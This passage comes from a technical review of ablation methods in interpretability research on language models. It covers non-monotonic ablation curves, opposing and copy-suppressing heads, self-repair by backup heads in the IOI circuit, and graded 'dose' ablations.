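*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues for describing interpretability results in the language of causal inference and warns against inferring stronger claims from sufficiency. If changing a set of components shifts the model's behaviour, the experiment has identified one way to control that behaviour. Calling the set "the mechanism" adds the claims that the behaviour fails without it and that no other set would work as well. The OR model is a counterexample to both. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supports. They recommend testing with both noising and denoising.

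They go further and argue that interventions averaged over many prompts can't establish necessity at all. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done on a specific prompt without the circuit, and argue that testing it requires a model of what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for ablation studies, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the circuit, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

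Whether the IOI name movers are "necessary" depends on what stays fixed when a researcher ablates them. If the backup heads are held at their activations from the intact run, the model loses everything the name movers contributed directly. If the backup heads can respond, the logit difference drops by only 5%. Researchers therefore need to state which experiment they mean.

### A case where both tests pass

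Gao and colleagues' models with mostly zero weights provide the clearest example of small circuits that pass both tests. For each of 20 Python tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. These circuits could do the tasks alone, and performance collapsed without them. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

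Ablating the circuit is more informative here than it would be for a hand-assembled circuit. The pruning favours small, sufficient circuits, so it tends to discard redundant paths, as in Chen and colleagues' analysis. If these models had contained complete duplicate paths, the discarded ones would have preserved the behaviour after the circuit was ablated. The behaviour collapsed, which suggests that there were few such duplicates. This is plausible given Gao and colleagues' training method, since a model with few connections is unlikely to use more neurons than it needs.

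Some redundancy still survived in the circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested, where Gao and colleagues removed a few apparently redundant parts by hand and scaled up others to compensate. The approach is also hard to apply to the models people use. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

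## When removing more components does less damage

The circuit-only and circuit-removed runs each ablate one large set of components at once. Neither tests the sets in between, where a model may do worse with part of a mechanism ablated than with all of it ablated. A researcher has to ablate components in steps to find such cases.

### The sweep and its curves

Researchers order the components, usually from most to least important, and ablate them one at a time without restoring the earlier ones. They record the average performance over all prompts after each ablation, until only the empty circuit is left. The resulting curve runs from $v(N)$ to $v(\varnothing)$. Each step measures one component's effect given everything already ablated, which may differ from its effect in the intact model.

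A second curve starts from the empty circuit and restores the components in the same order. After $k$ steps, the ablation curve gives the model's performance without its top $k$ components, and the restoration curve gives the performance of those $k$ components alone. The curves pass through different sets of components, so the second isn't the first in reverse. Together they test necessity and sufficiency at every $k$.

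If $v$ is monotone, the ablation curve never rises and the restoration curve never falls. A point above $v(N)$ means the ablated model outperforms the intact one, and a point below $v(\varnothing)$ means partial ablation does more damage than complete ablation.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as more of the heads that seemed to matter for inducing an abstract rule were ablated. In a control sweep, the lowest-scoring head in the same layer was ablated in place of each of these heads, and the probability fell as far only after nearly all heads were ablated.

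### One model, four subsets

Suppose that a helpful component adds 4.0 to the logit difference, an opposing component subtracts 1.5, and nothing else contributes:

| Intact components | Logit difference | Normalised score | Distance from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 100% | 0 points |
| Helpful only | 4.0 | 160% | 60 points |
| Opposing only | −1.5 | −60% | 160 points |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 100 points |

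The components don't interact, so removing the helpful one always subtracts 4.0 and removing the opposing one always adds 1.5, whatever the order. Ablating the helpful component first gives 100%, −60%, 0%, which looks like a collapse followed by a partial recovery. Ablating the opposing one first gives 100%, 160%, 0%, which looks like an improvement followed by a collapse.

The order of removal also affects the score of a one-component circuit. Dropping the opposing component first leaves a circuit that scores 160%, while dropping the helpful component first leaves one that scores −60%, which is further from the full model's score than the empty circuit's is. The helpful component passes by itself if the threshold is "at least 80%", but the smallest passing circuit has two components if the threshold is "within 20 points of the model".

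Size cut-offs can mislead even more when there are more components. If we split the helpful component into H1, worth 2.5, and H2, worth 1.5, and call the opposing one O, then H1 alone scores exactly 100%. Adding H2 raises the score to 160%, while adding O instead lowers it to 40%, and a ranking by magnitude can't choose between them because H2 and O tie. All three together score 100% again. Someone who stops at one component reports a perfect circuit, although it omits two components that the model uses and whose effects happen to cancel.

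The choice of cut-off also affects comparisons between real models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the IOI circuits of a standard model and an adversarially trained one by the first edge count at which each reached a given faithfulness. The standard model had the smaller circuit at 70%, and the two tied at 80–85%. At 95%, the adversarially trained model needed 2,000 edges and the standard one needed 16,000. This measure is also risky if the faithfulness curve is not monotone, because a larger circuit may fall below the threshold again.

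### Opposing heads and copy suppression

The two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, both numbered from 0), are clear examples of opposing components. Wang and colleagues replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the output with its value from a three-name sentence, and the logit difference rose substantially when they did this to either of these two heads.

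Removing more components also did less damage in the IOI faithfulness results given earlier. The full circuit scores 0.46 below the model, while the naive circuit, a subset of the full one, scores within 0.1 of the model. Ablating 13 more heads, including both negative name movers, therefore raised performance by at least 0.36.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what head 10.7 does outside this task. Its mechanism has three steps:

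1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

They tested the second and third steps separately, using the head's weights. In an idealised setting where the model predicts a single word, the head attended most strongly to that word for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the word it attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. They then ablated everything the head does except these two steps. On ordinary web text, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by how much closer the output stayed to the full model's than when they ablated the head's entire direct effect.

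This account also explains the head's role in IOI. The name movers copy "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses confidently copied words whether or not they are correct. On web text the suppression lowers the model's loss, because naive copying is often wrong. An opposing component on one task can therefore be a useful part of the model, and a circuit that omits it overshoots. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods which look only for components that help complete a task will miss such heads and give unfaithful explanations. (Head 10.7 also relaxes when the name movers are ablated, a form of compensation that the next section covers.)

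### Ablations that improve accuracy

If useful heads can oppose the right answer on particular tasks, removing them should improve performance on those tasks. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for such heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, measured accuracy on a discovery set, and kept the ten heads whose removal raised accuracy most. They then tried every pair and triple of these ten, chose the best set of up to three heads, and fixed that choice before testing it on new examples.

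Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task:

| Task (number of test examples) | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1,000) | 70.40% → 83.50% | 89.50% → 90.90% | 68.00% → 74.30% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions (3,270) | 82.57% → 84.92% | 80.21% → 82.35% | 78.72% → 81.25% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (10,042) | 75.75% → 77.05% | 75.02% → 76.66% | 71.64% → 73.78% |
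| MBPP, short programs (500) | 50.40% → 52.00% | 60.40% → 62.20% | 47.80% → 53.00% |

The held-out test matters because the best of hundreds of ablations would look good on the discovery set by luck alone. Held-out results still contain sampling noise. If an ablation changes the outcome on $d$ examples and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the net gain has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}$. SmolLM3 gains a net 131 arithmetic problems, which is more than four standard deviations even if all 1,000 outcomes changed. On MBPP it gains a net 8 problems, which is within two standard deviations of zero if the ablation changed 16 or more outcomes.

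Nguyen and colleagues also offer a theory of how training could produce such heads. Their toy model learns two tasks that share an input feature. Task A should ignore the feature, and task B should multiply it by $a$. The model cannot distinguish the tasks, so joint training settles on multiplying the feature by $a/2$, which gives each task a squared error of $a^2/4$. They prove that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each feature in one of three heads. With probability 4/9, the head with the shared feature carries neither task-specific feature. Deleting that head reduces A's error to zero and raises B's to $a^2$. The deletion improves task A even though training had reached the best compromise between the two tasks.

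This is a plausible explanation of opposing components, but it doesn't show what the removed heads in SmolLM3 were doing. Accuracy on yes/no questions, for example, might rise simply because zeroing a head shifts answers towards the more common label. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how stable the selected heads are across discovery samples. The search can also miss sets of heads that improve accuracy only when removed together, so failing to find a beneficial set wouldn't show that none exists.

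Similar gains appear elsewhere. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, one at a time. Removing a single harmful head raised average recall on image retrieval by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed heads in code-completion tasks, and a 15-billion-parameter model gained up to 271 correct predictions before performance collapsed. Removing the heads with the most positive importance scores produced early gains, as did removing those with the most negative scores. If the scores correctly measured helpfulness, opposing heads alone would not explain the gains from removing positively scored heads. The paper suggests that removal resolves competition between circuits, but this remains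 a guess.

### Parts that mislead when left alone

A component can also help in the intact model but do harm once the components it works with are removed. Suppose one component copies names into the output and another suppresses the repeated name. Together they give a logit difference of 3. Copying alone favours the repeated name and gives −1, while suppression alone gives 0. Ablating suppression and then copying produces the sequence 3, −1, 0. This has the same shape as the helpful-first sweep above, even though neither component opposes the right answer in the intact model.

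*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a similar effect during training, when performance on choosing the right name dips below chance before recovering. At the lowest point, the models already write the repeated name into the output, but suppression develops later. In the mature models, which have 160 million to 1 billion parameters, the most important suppressing head attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers its logit. Although this evidence comes from training rather than ablation, it shows that a model with copying but no suppression can perform worse than a model with neither.

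Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report a partial circuit that scores below the empty one. Their addition circuit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made up of the top 5% of edges, scored −0.17 on a task that asks which object is in which box. A score of zero matches the model's behaviour on a counterfactual prompt, where the correct answer is a different object. The negative score therefore means that restoring the circuit's edges pushed the model further towards the wrong object than the counterfactual prompt did.

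Many of the addition circuit's edges seem harmless when combined with other edges. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.70 on the box task, although 43% of its edges were also in the addition circuit (most of these were in the box circuit too). This is consistent with some components harming performance when isolated, but a single score can't rule out that the counterfactual activations affected the result.

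### Replacement values that carry a wrong signal

The third source of reversals is the experiment itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, with activations from altered sentences. These heads carry two signals, the repeated name itself and its position. Inverting the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, inverting the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and inverting both lowered it to −3.16.

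The model then preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. A simple sum of the two signals fits these results well and predicts a score of 0 when neither signal is present. Most of the drop below 0 therefore comes from the false signal the replacement introduced. Ablating the name movers and their backups as well should bring the score back towards 0, because few heads would remain to act on the false signal. The reversal in such a sweep would be weak evidence about how the intact model works.

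### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for a cause, a researcher should check that the reversal exists in $v$ itself, since a small denominator can exaggerate a reversal in a ratio. The researcher can then test for sampling noise by drawing prompts with replacement about a thousand times and recomputing both neighbouring values on each draw. If the sign of their difference varies across draws, the data don't establish a reversal. Where the true curve is flat, about half of the steps will go up by chance, so a rise picked out from a long sweep needs confirmation on fresh prompts.

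Rai and colleagues apply a similar rule when they test a circuit on other versions of its task. They count a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeds a noise level estimated by this kind of resampling, called bootstrapping. Noise explains many apparent reversals. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) removed parts of prompts rather than components, and found non-monotonic results in nine experiments. It treats five as insubstantial, four of them because the inversion was well within the spread across models. In the remaining four, leaving more text in the prompt made predictions worse, probably because the models read a placeholder such as "some points" as a real value. Such a placeholder is closely analogous to a misleading replacement activation.

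For a reversal that survives, take the component whose removal brought the score back up and measure its effect at both ends of the curve:

| Cause | Ablate it in the intact model | Restore it to the empty circuit | Repeat with other replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing component | Score rises | Score falls | Reversal persists |
| Part that misleads alone | Score falls | Score falls | Reversal persists |
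| Wrong signal from the replacement | Score falls | Score falls | Reversal shrinks or disappears |

The first two experiments identify opposing components but can't separate the other two causes, because name movers that receive an inverted signal produce the same results as a part that misleads without its partner. Changing the replacement value separates them. A mean over three-name sentences carries no information about which name to avoid, so the name movers should no longer favour the wrong one. If they still do, the cause is in what remains of the mechanism. Testing one alternative value isn't enough, because zeros, for example, can disrupt a model in their own way. A better comparison uses a mean and resampled activations from two different sets of prompts. Real cases may also mix causes, and then changing the replacement value shrinks the reversal without removing it.

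*FlyHack* (2026) shows how much this check can matter. It studied models of the fly's visual system with 604 connections, searching greedily for small sets of connections that reproduced the full model's response on at least six of eight moving patterns. With zeros as the replacement values, the search found no successful set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models. With means taken over the same stimulus, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained a path from the light receptors to the output. The other 13 could not have transmitted the image, so the replacement values must have supplied the information.

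### How common are reversals?

Opposing contributions seem to be everywhere at a fine enough scale. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the direct contributions of individual MLP units and attention channels to the predicted word. Across the models tested, the contributions against that word totalled a median of seven times the net contribution, so a net contribution of 1 would be the difference between about 8 for the word and 7 against it. Oskin argues that the opposing part is mostly a by-product of how the model keeps its residual stream organised, not a rival circuit. Either way, the score can rise or fall during a sweep depending on which contributions the sweep removes first.

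Improvements from removing a few well-chosen heads also look common, since Nguyen and colleagues found one in each of their twelve tests. But they were searching for improvements, so their result shows that such sets of heads exist, not that an arbitrary sweep is likely to find one. Partial ablations that score below the empty circuit are rarer in published results, perhaps because few researchers report the whole curve. Averaging over prompts also makes them rarer, as Wu and colleagues found that averaged curves were closer to monotone than curves for single prompts.

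*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* measured all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads. These subsets form 5,120 pairs that differ by exactly one head. The share of pairs in which the larger set scores lower would show how often reversals occur among those heads.

### What non-monotonicity does to a search

The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so researchers use shortcuts to search them. Nguyen and colleagues' models have 576 or 672 heads. With 576 heads, there are about 31.7 million possible triples, and their method tries 120. The usual shortcut is to score each component once, in the intact model, and keep the best. This works if a component's effect is the same whatever else is ablated.

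In the IOI circuit, a head's effect depends on which other heads have been ablated. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* found that heads 9.9 and 10.0, two of the three name movers, have almost no effect when ablated singly but contribute in pairs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that once the name movers are ablated, the effect of head 10.2, a backup, grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 10.7 changes from negative to positive (0.27). By contrast, in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that feeds it, ablating either head reduces the other's effect. A ranking of heads from the intact model therefore becomes outdated as the sweep removes more of them.

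More accurate scores for single components don't solve this. In the fly models, *FlyHack* ranked connections by their exact individual effects under zero ablation. The top-ranked set still needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to reproduce the behaviour.

Greedy pruning updates its measurements after every deletion, but it can still stop too early, as in the exclusive-or network described earlier. In the model with H1, H2 and O, suppose a circuit passes if it scores within 20 points of the full model. Deleting H1, H2 or O gives 0%, 40% or 160% respectively, so every single deletion fails and the pruner keeps all three components, even though H1 alone would pass. The pruner would find that smaller circuit if it tried deleting pairs after the single deletions failed. This takes little compute for small circuits, since 26 components have only 325 pairs.

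However, the smaller circuit isn't always the better explanation. In the exclusive-or network, the two redundant parts cancel on every input, so dropping them loses nothing. H2 and O might cancel only on average, and a circuit without them would then fail on individual prompts, so a pruner that gets stuck may be keeping parts the model needs.

### What the minimality guarantees assume

Hadad and colleagues guarantee that greedy pruning leaves no removable group of components, but this holds only for monotonic tests. Without monotonicity, the search can still ensure that no remaining component can be removed on its own, but only by making repeated passes until no single deletion succeeds. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of components.

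Hadad and colleagues construct a monotone test rather than assuming that neural networks are monotone in general. A circuit passes only if its output stays close to the model's for every input in a continuous region, and for every set of activations that the components outside the circuit could take on a region at least as large. Adding a component to a passing circuit replaces an imposed activation with a computed one. If the test already covered that computed value, the larger circuit must pass too. H1 alone would fail such a test, because its score differs from the model's when H2 is active and O is not.

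The proof also requires that activations taken from different inputs can be combined into a state the network could produce. This condition is hard for a transformer to meet because a late head's output depends on the outputs of early heads, so many combinations never occur on any single prompt.

Their method for finding the smallest faithful circuit also assumes monotonicity. It deletes small groups of components from the full model and records each group whose deletion makes the model fail the test. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each recorded group, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower bound on circuit size. This reasoning fails in the three-component example with the 20-point tolerance. Deleting any one component makes the model fail the test, so the method gives a lower bound of three, even though a single component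 can form a faithful circuit.

Hadad and colleagues tested the approach on small image classifiers. Circuits found with ordinary zero or mean replacement met the stricter standard for replacement values in only 33–63% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the certified circuits always met it and were about the same size. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, certifying a circuit took about 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search. Verification tools can't yet handle the largest models, so researchers who prune language models have to rely on spot checks such as deleting pairs of components and repeating the search in a different order.

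## Varying the strength of an ablation, and compensation by other components

Ablating all three name movers lowers the IOI logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads write the correct name into the output. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose direct effect on the output was large after the ablation, and named the top eight *backup name movers*. Only four of these closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

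*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows where the lost margin came back from. It splits the margin between the two names into the amounts that heads add directly to the output:

| | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

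The heads' effects don't quite add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. The backup heads explain only part of the recovery, since just over half of it came from other heads. These include the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop writing.

### The Hydra effect and normalisation

Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused it, since dropout trains a model to cope with missing activations. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole cause.

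One study compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top-ranked word with the damage from ablating that layer. The damage should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller. In the study's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top word's logit, lowered it less. The compensation was partial, and on average ablation still did damage.

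Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how models compensate for the ablation of single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. On some words the model overcorrected, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct word's logit.

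One cause is the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to influence, and a replacement that adds nothing to the logit,

$$\text{new logit} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{old logit} - d),$$

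where $d$ is the head's direct effect. With an old logit of 15, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the new logit is 14.79. The head's 0.5 is gone, but the logit has dropped by only 0.21. With a ratio of 1.05 the logit rises to 15.23, which is a reversal caused by nothing more than rescaling. Rushing and Nanda saw zero ablation do this to a head in the last layer of a small model, and they estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

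This effect affects logit differences less. Ablating the same head would remove 0.5 from a logit difference of 3.56, and normalisation with a ratio of 1.02 would restore only 0.06, leaving 3.12. Rescaling also can't change which name has the higher logit in this simple case.

The other cause of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda identified is a small set of MLP neurons that partly erase a head's output and erase less when the head is ablated. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

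### The effect on necessity scores

In the table above, the name movers directly supply 98% of the margin, yet their necessity score is only 0.28/2.57 = 11%. (Wang and colleagues got 5% using a different replacement value and different prompts.) The low score correctly indicates that the model can do the task without these heads, but it is a poor measure of how much the intact model relies on them.

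A researcher can measure the difference by *freezing* other components, which means holding them at their activations from the intact run so that they can't respond. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the eight backups after ablating the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The total loss of about 0.85 is still well short of 2.52, because the remaining heads were free to respond. (The earlier discussion of necessity simplified this point. To lose the name movers' whole direct contribution, one has to freeze every later component and the normalisation, not just the backups.)

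### Ablating by degrees

Running the model with a component intact and then fully ablated gives two points, which can't show how the compensation developed in between. Graded ablation fills in the curve. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled down the name movers' output in four steps and, at each step, measured how much extra damage it did to ablate a backup as well:

| Share of name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
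|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.583 | 2.502 | 2.441 | 2.398 | 2.357 |
| Extra damage from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The backups' importance grew by nearly the same amount at every step. The margin fell throughout, but it fell about twice as much in the first step as in the last.

Ahmad and colleagues build a more general scale. Their models read a statement and answer "True" or "False". Each statement has a partner with the opposite answer, which differs only in the fact asserted (Paris instead of Rome, say). They first identify a *core* in each model, one or two MLP neurons that account for 53–57% of its preference for the right answer. They then set a core neuron's activation to

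$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the clean value, and $\lambda$ is the *dose*. This is the scale from the first section, with the clean value at +1, the midpoint at 0 and the partner's value at −1. Despite the name, a lower dose means a stronger ablation.

Solving for $\lambda$ gives the dose that any replacement value $v$ delivers:

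$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, and averages 4.2 over the dataset. On the true statement, the usual replacements deliver these doses:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Partner's activation | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |
| Dataset mean | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Activation from another true statement | about 5 | about +1 |
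| Activation from another false statement | about 3 | about −1 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron far past the opposite answer's value, although researchers normally describe it as only removing the signal. Resampling either changes almost nothing or swaps the answer, depending on the draw. Mean ablation looks safe in this example, but it can strengthen the signal it was supposed to remove. On a pair where the neuron's values are 4.1 and 3.9, the same mean of 4.2 gives a dose of +2.

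Mean ablation was close to neutral on average in Ahmad and colleagues' data, but its dose reached 5.1 in magnitude on individual pairs. For two of the IOI name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, the typical dose was almost exactly 0, yet the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. If later components respond in proportion to the dose, their response to a random dose will also be random, which could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda found.

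A single neuron's activation is one number, so any replacement value can be placed on this scale with simple algebra. A whole head outputs a vector, and a zero or mean replacement usually lies off the line through the two clean vectors, so a single dose describes only the part of the replacement along that line.

### The dose law

To see how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

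1. Run the statement with the core held at dose $\lambda$, and record the margin between the right and wrong answers.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core held at dose $\lambda$, measured on the partner's scale, and record the later component's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with that activation substituted into the later component, and record the margin again.

The component's contribution is the first margin minus the second. It is positive if the component supports the right answer in a model whose core is at that dose, and negative if it works against it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they find that the contribution is approximately

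$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda.$$

A linear component would follow this law exactly. Suppose its activation is $b + s + k\lambda$ on the statement and $b - s - k\lambda$ on the partner, where $k\lambda$ comes from the core and $s$ is information about the answer from elsewhere. If each unit of activation adds $w$ to the margin, substituting the partner's value removes $2ws + 2wk\lambda$. "Own" is therefore the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and the gain is negative when the core's signal lowers the component's contribution to the margin. Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative gain *counterweights* and those with positive gain *relays*.

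A hypothetical counterweight with an own value of 0.5 and a gain of −1.5 contributes −1.0 at dose +1, 0.5 at dose 0 and 2.0 at dose −1. A researcher who compared only the clean run with the full swap would see it change from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might well conclude that the ablation had switched it on. According to the law, only the component's input has changed.

A counterweight isn't necessarily an opposing component. Its contribution in the intact model is own plus gain, so a counterweight with own 2.0 and gain −1.5 would contribute +0.5, and one with own 1.5 and the same gain would contribute nothing. Some real counterweights help in the intact model, such as one in Mistral with own 0.30 and gain −0.08, which contributes about 0.22.

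### Results in four models and on IOI

Ahmad and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They searched the weights for candidate components, which they call directions, that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". Of the 81 candidates that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Seven of the other 13 had gains close to zero, and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

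They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance in the test results. Responses levelled off past a dose of −1, so the linear law doesn't cover a typical zero ablation like the one in the table.

The test shows that the response is smooth and close to linear, but doesn't establish that it is exactly linear. Interpolating between the measured points on either side predicted the new results better, and a curve with a quadratic term did better still. The law also needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. Without them, its predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

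Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in the components checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because the two kinds of ablation can affect the residual stream differently. Deleting a signal reduces the stream's norm, but replacing it with the activation from a paired input need not.

On IOI, the core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and a partner prompt swapped the two names. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, and seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppressing negative name mover, which normally opposes the answer, had a gain of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. The five backup name movers among the seven had gains between −0.02 and −0.13.

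Two backups showed no measurable gain. The last of the ten, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response because it reads the core largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues held 10.7 fixed along with the core, 11.10's response also became a straight line.

### Released opposition or recruited backups?

The older picture of self-repair is that backups stay idle until something fails and then take over. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were responding to the core all along, and that ablation merely releases the opposition. Both accounts can produce identical results in the clean run and the full swap, so the evidence has to come from the doses in between:

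| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own 0.5, gain −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Component that switches on below 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first small reduction in a component's output is the most informative because it distinguishes components that respond immediately from backups that stay inactive until the signal is weak enough.

The measured responses look much more like the first row, and so does the rise in the backups' importance on IOI, even though *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes those heads as dormant. The disagreement is partly about what "dormant" means. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls a head dormant if ablating it in the intact model changes little, and a counterweight whose own signal and opposition cancel would fit that description. Ahmad and colleagues' thesis fails only if a component has no *gain* in the intact model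 and acquires one after ablation, which they acknowledge they haven't ruled out in other settings.

The weights provide a second piece of evidence. Components whose input weights align better with the core's output tend to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the connection exists before any ablation. However, alignment predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

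There are two reasons for caution. First, the published curves are averages over hundreds of prompts, so they could look smooth even if components switched on abruptly, but at different doses on different prompts. Curves for single prompts would show whether this happens. Second, backup head 10.6 may be a counterexample. Its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed all three name movers, but its gain in Ahmad and colleagues' test was indistinguishable from zero. This case is unresolved because the two experiments differ in what they ablate and measure, and because all ten IOI heads had reliable gains under an alternative reference convention.

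The evidence for the thesis is good within the narrow range Ahmad and colleagues tested, which covers one true-or-false task read at a single word, plus ten heads in GPT-2 small. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects how they chose the candidates, so it is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in the rest of the model.

### When compensation flattens a damage curve and when it reverses it

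In the linear model above, moving the core from +1 to −1 increases what the hypothetical counterweight adds to the margin by $-2wk$, or 1.5 points. Its measured contribution rises by twice as much, 3.0 points, because the partner's activation moves in the opposite direction. If the same change would lower the margin by 4 points with the counterweight frozen, it lowers the margin by only 2.5 points when the counterweight can vary, so the damage curve is flatter but still falls.

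If the swap would lower the margin by only 1 point with the counterweight frozen, the margin instead rises by 0.5 when the counterweight can respond, and ablating the core improves the model. Compensation reverses the curve only when it is larger than the loss it offsets. In that case, the core's direct effect in the intact model was helpful, but its total effect, including its effects on later components, was already lowering the score.

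If all the effects are linear, the margin follows a straight line as ablation strength changes, so it can't fall and then recover. A dip partway through a graded ablation therefore points to something nonlinear, such as a component that switches on only once the ablation is strong enough, a change in normalisation, or an ablation strength outside the range where the linear relationship holds.

In published cases, self-repair flattens the curve on average. The IOI margin fell at every step of the graded ablation, and McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer still did damage on average. Overcorrection appears mainly on individual words, so when a sweep's averaged curve rises, the opposing heads from the previous section are a likelier cause than backups. Backups more often delay the score's collapse, because a ranking made in the intact model puts them near the bottom and the score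 holds up until the sweep reaches them.

### Finding backups by ablating heads together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backups by comparing joint ablations with separate ones:

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

These effects are strongly non-additive (see the first section) and follow the OR pattern described in the section on necessity. Ablating all eleven heads does more damage than ablating either group alone, so there is no reversal.

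The figures also give a rough estimate of how much the backups compensate. Ablating the backups causes a drop of 0.30 when the name movers are present and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when they are absent. The difference, 0.72, estimates how much more the backups contribute once the name movers are removed. The freezing experiment gave another estimate of the same quantity, 0.57. This interaction would appear even if every backup responded linearly to the name movers, so non-additivity alone doesn't show that any component switched on.

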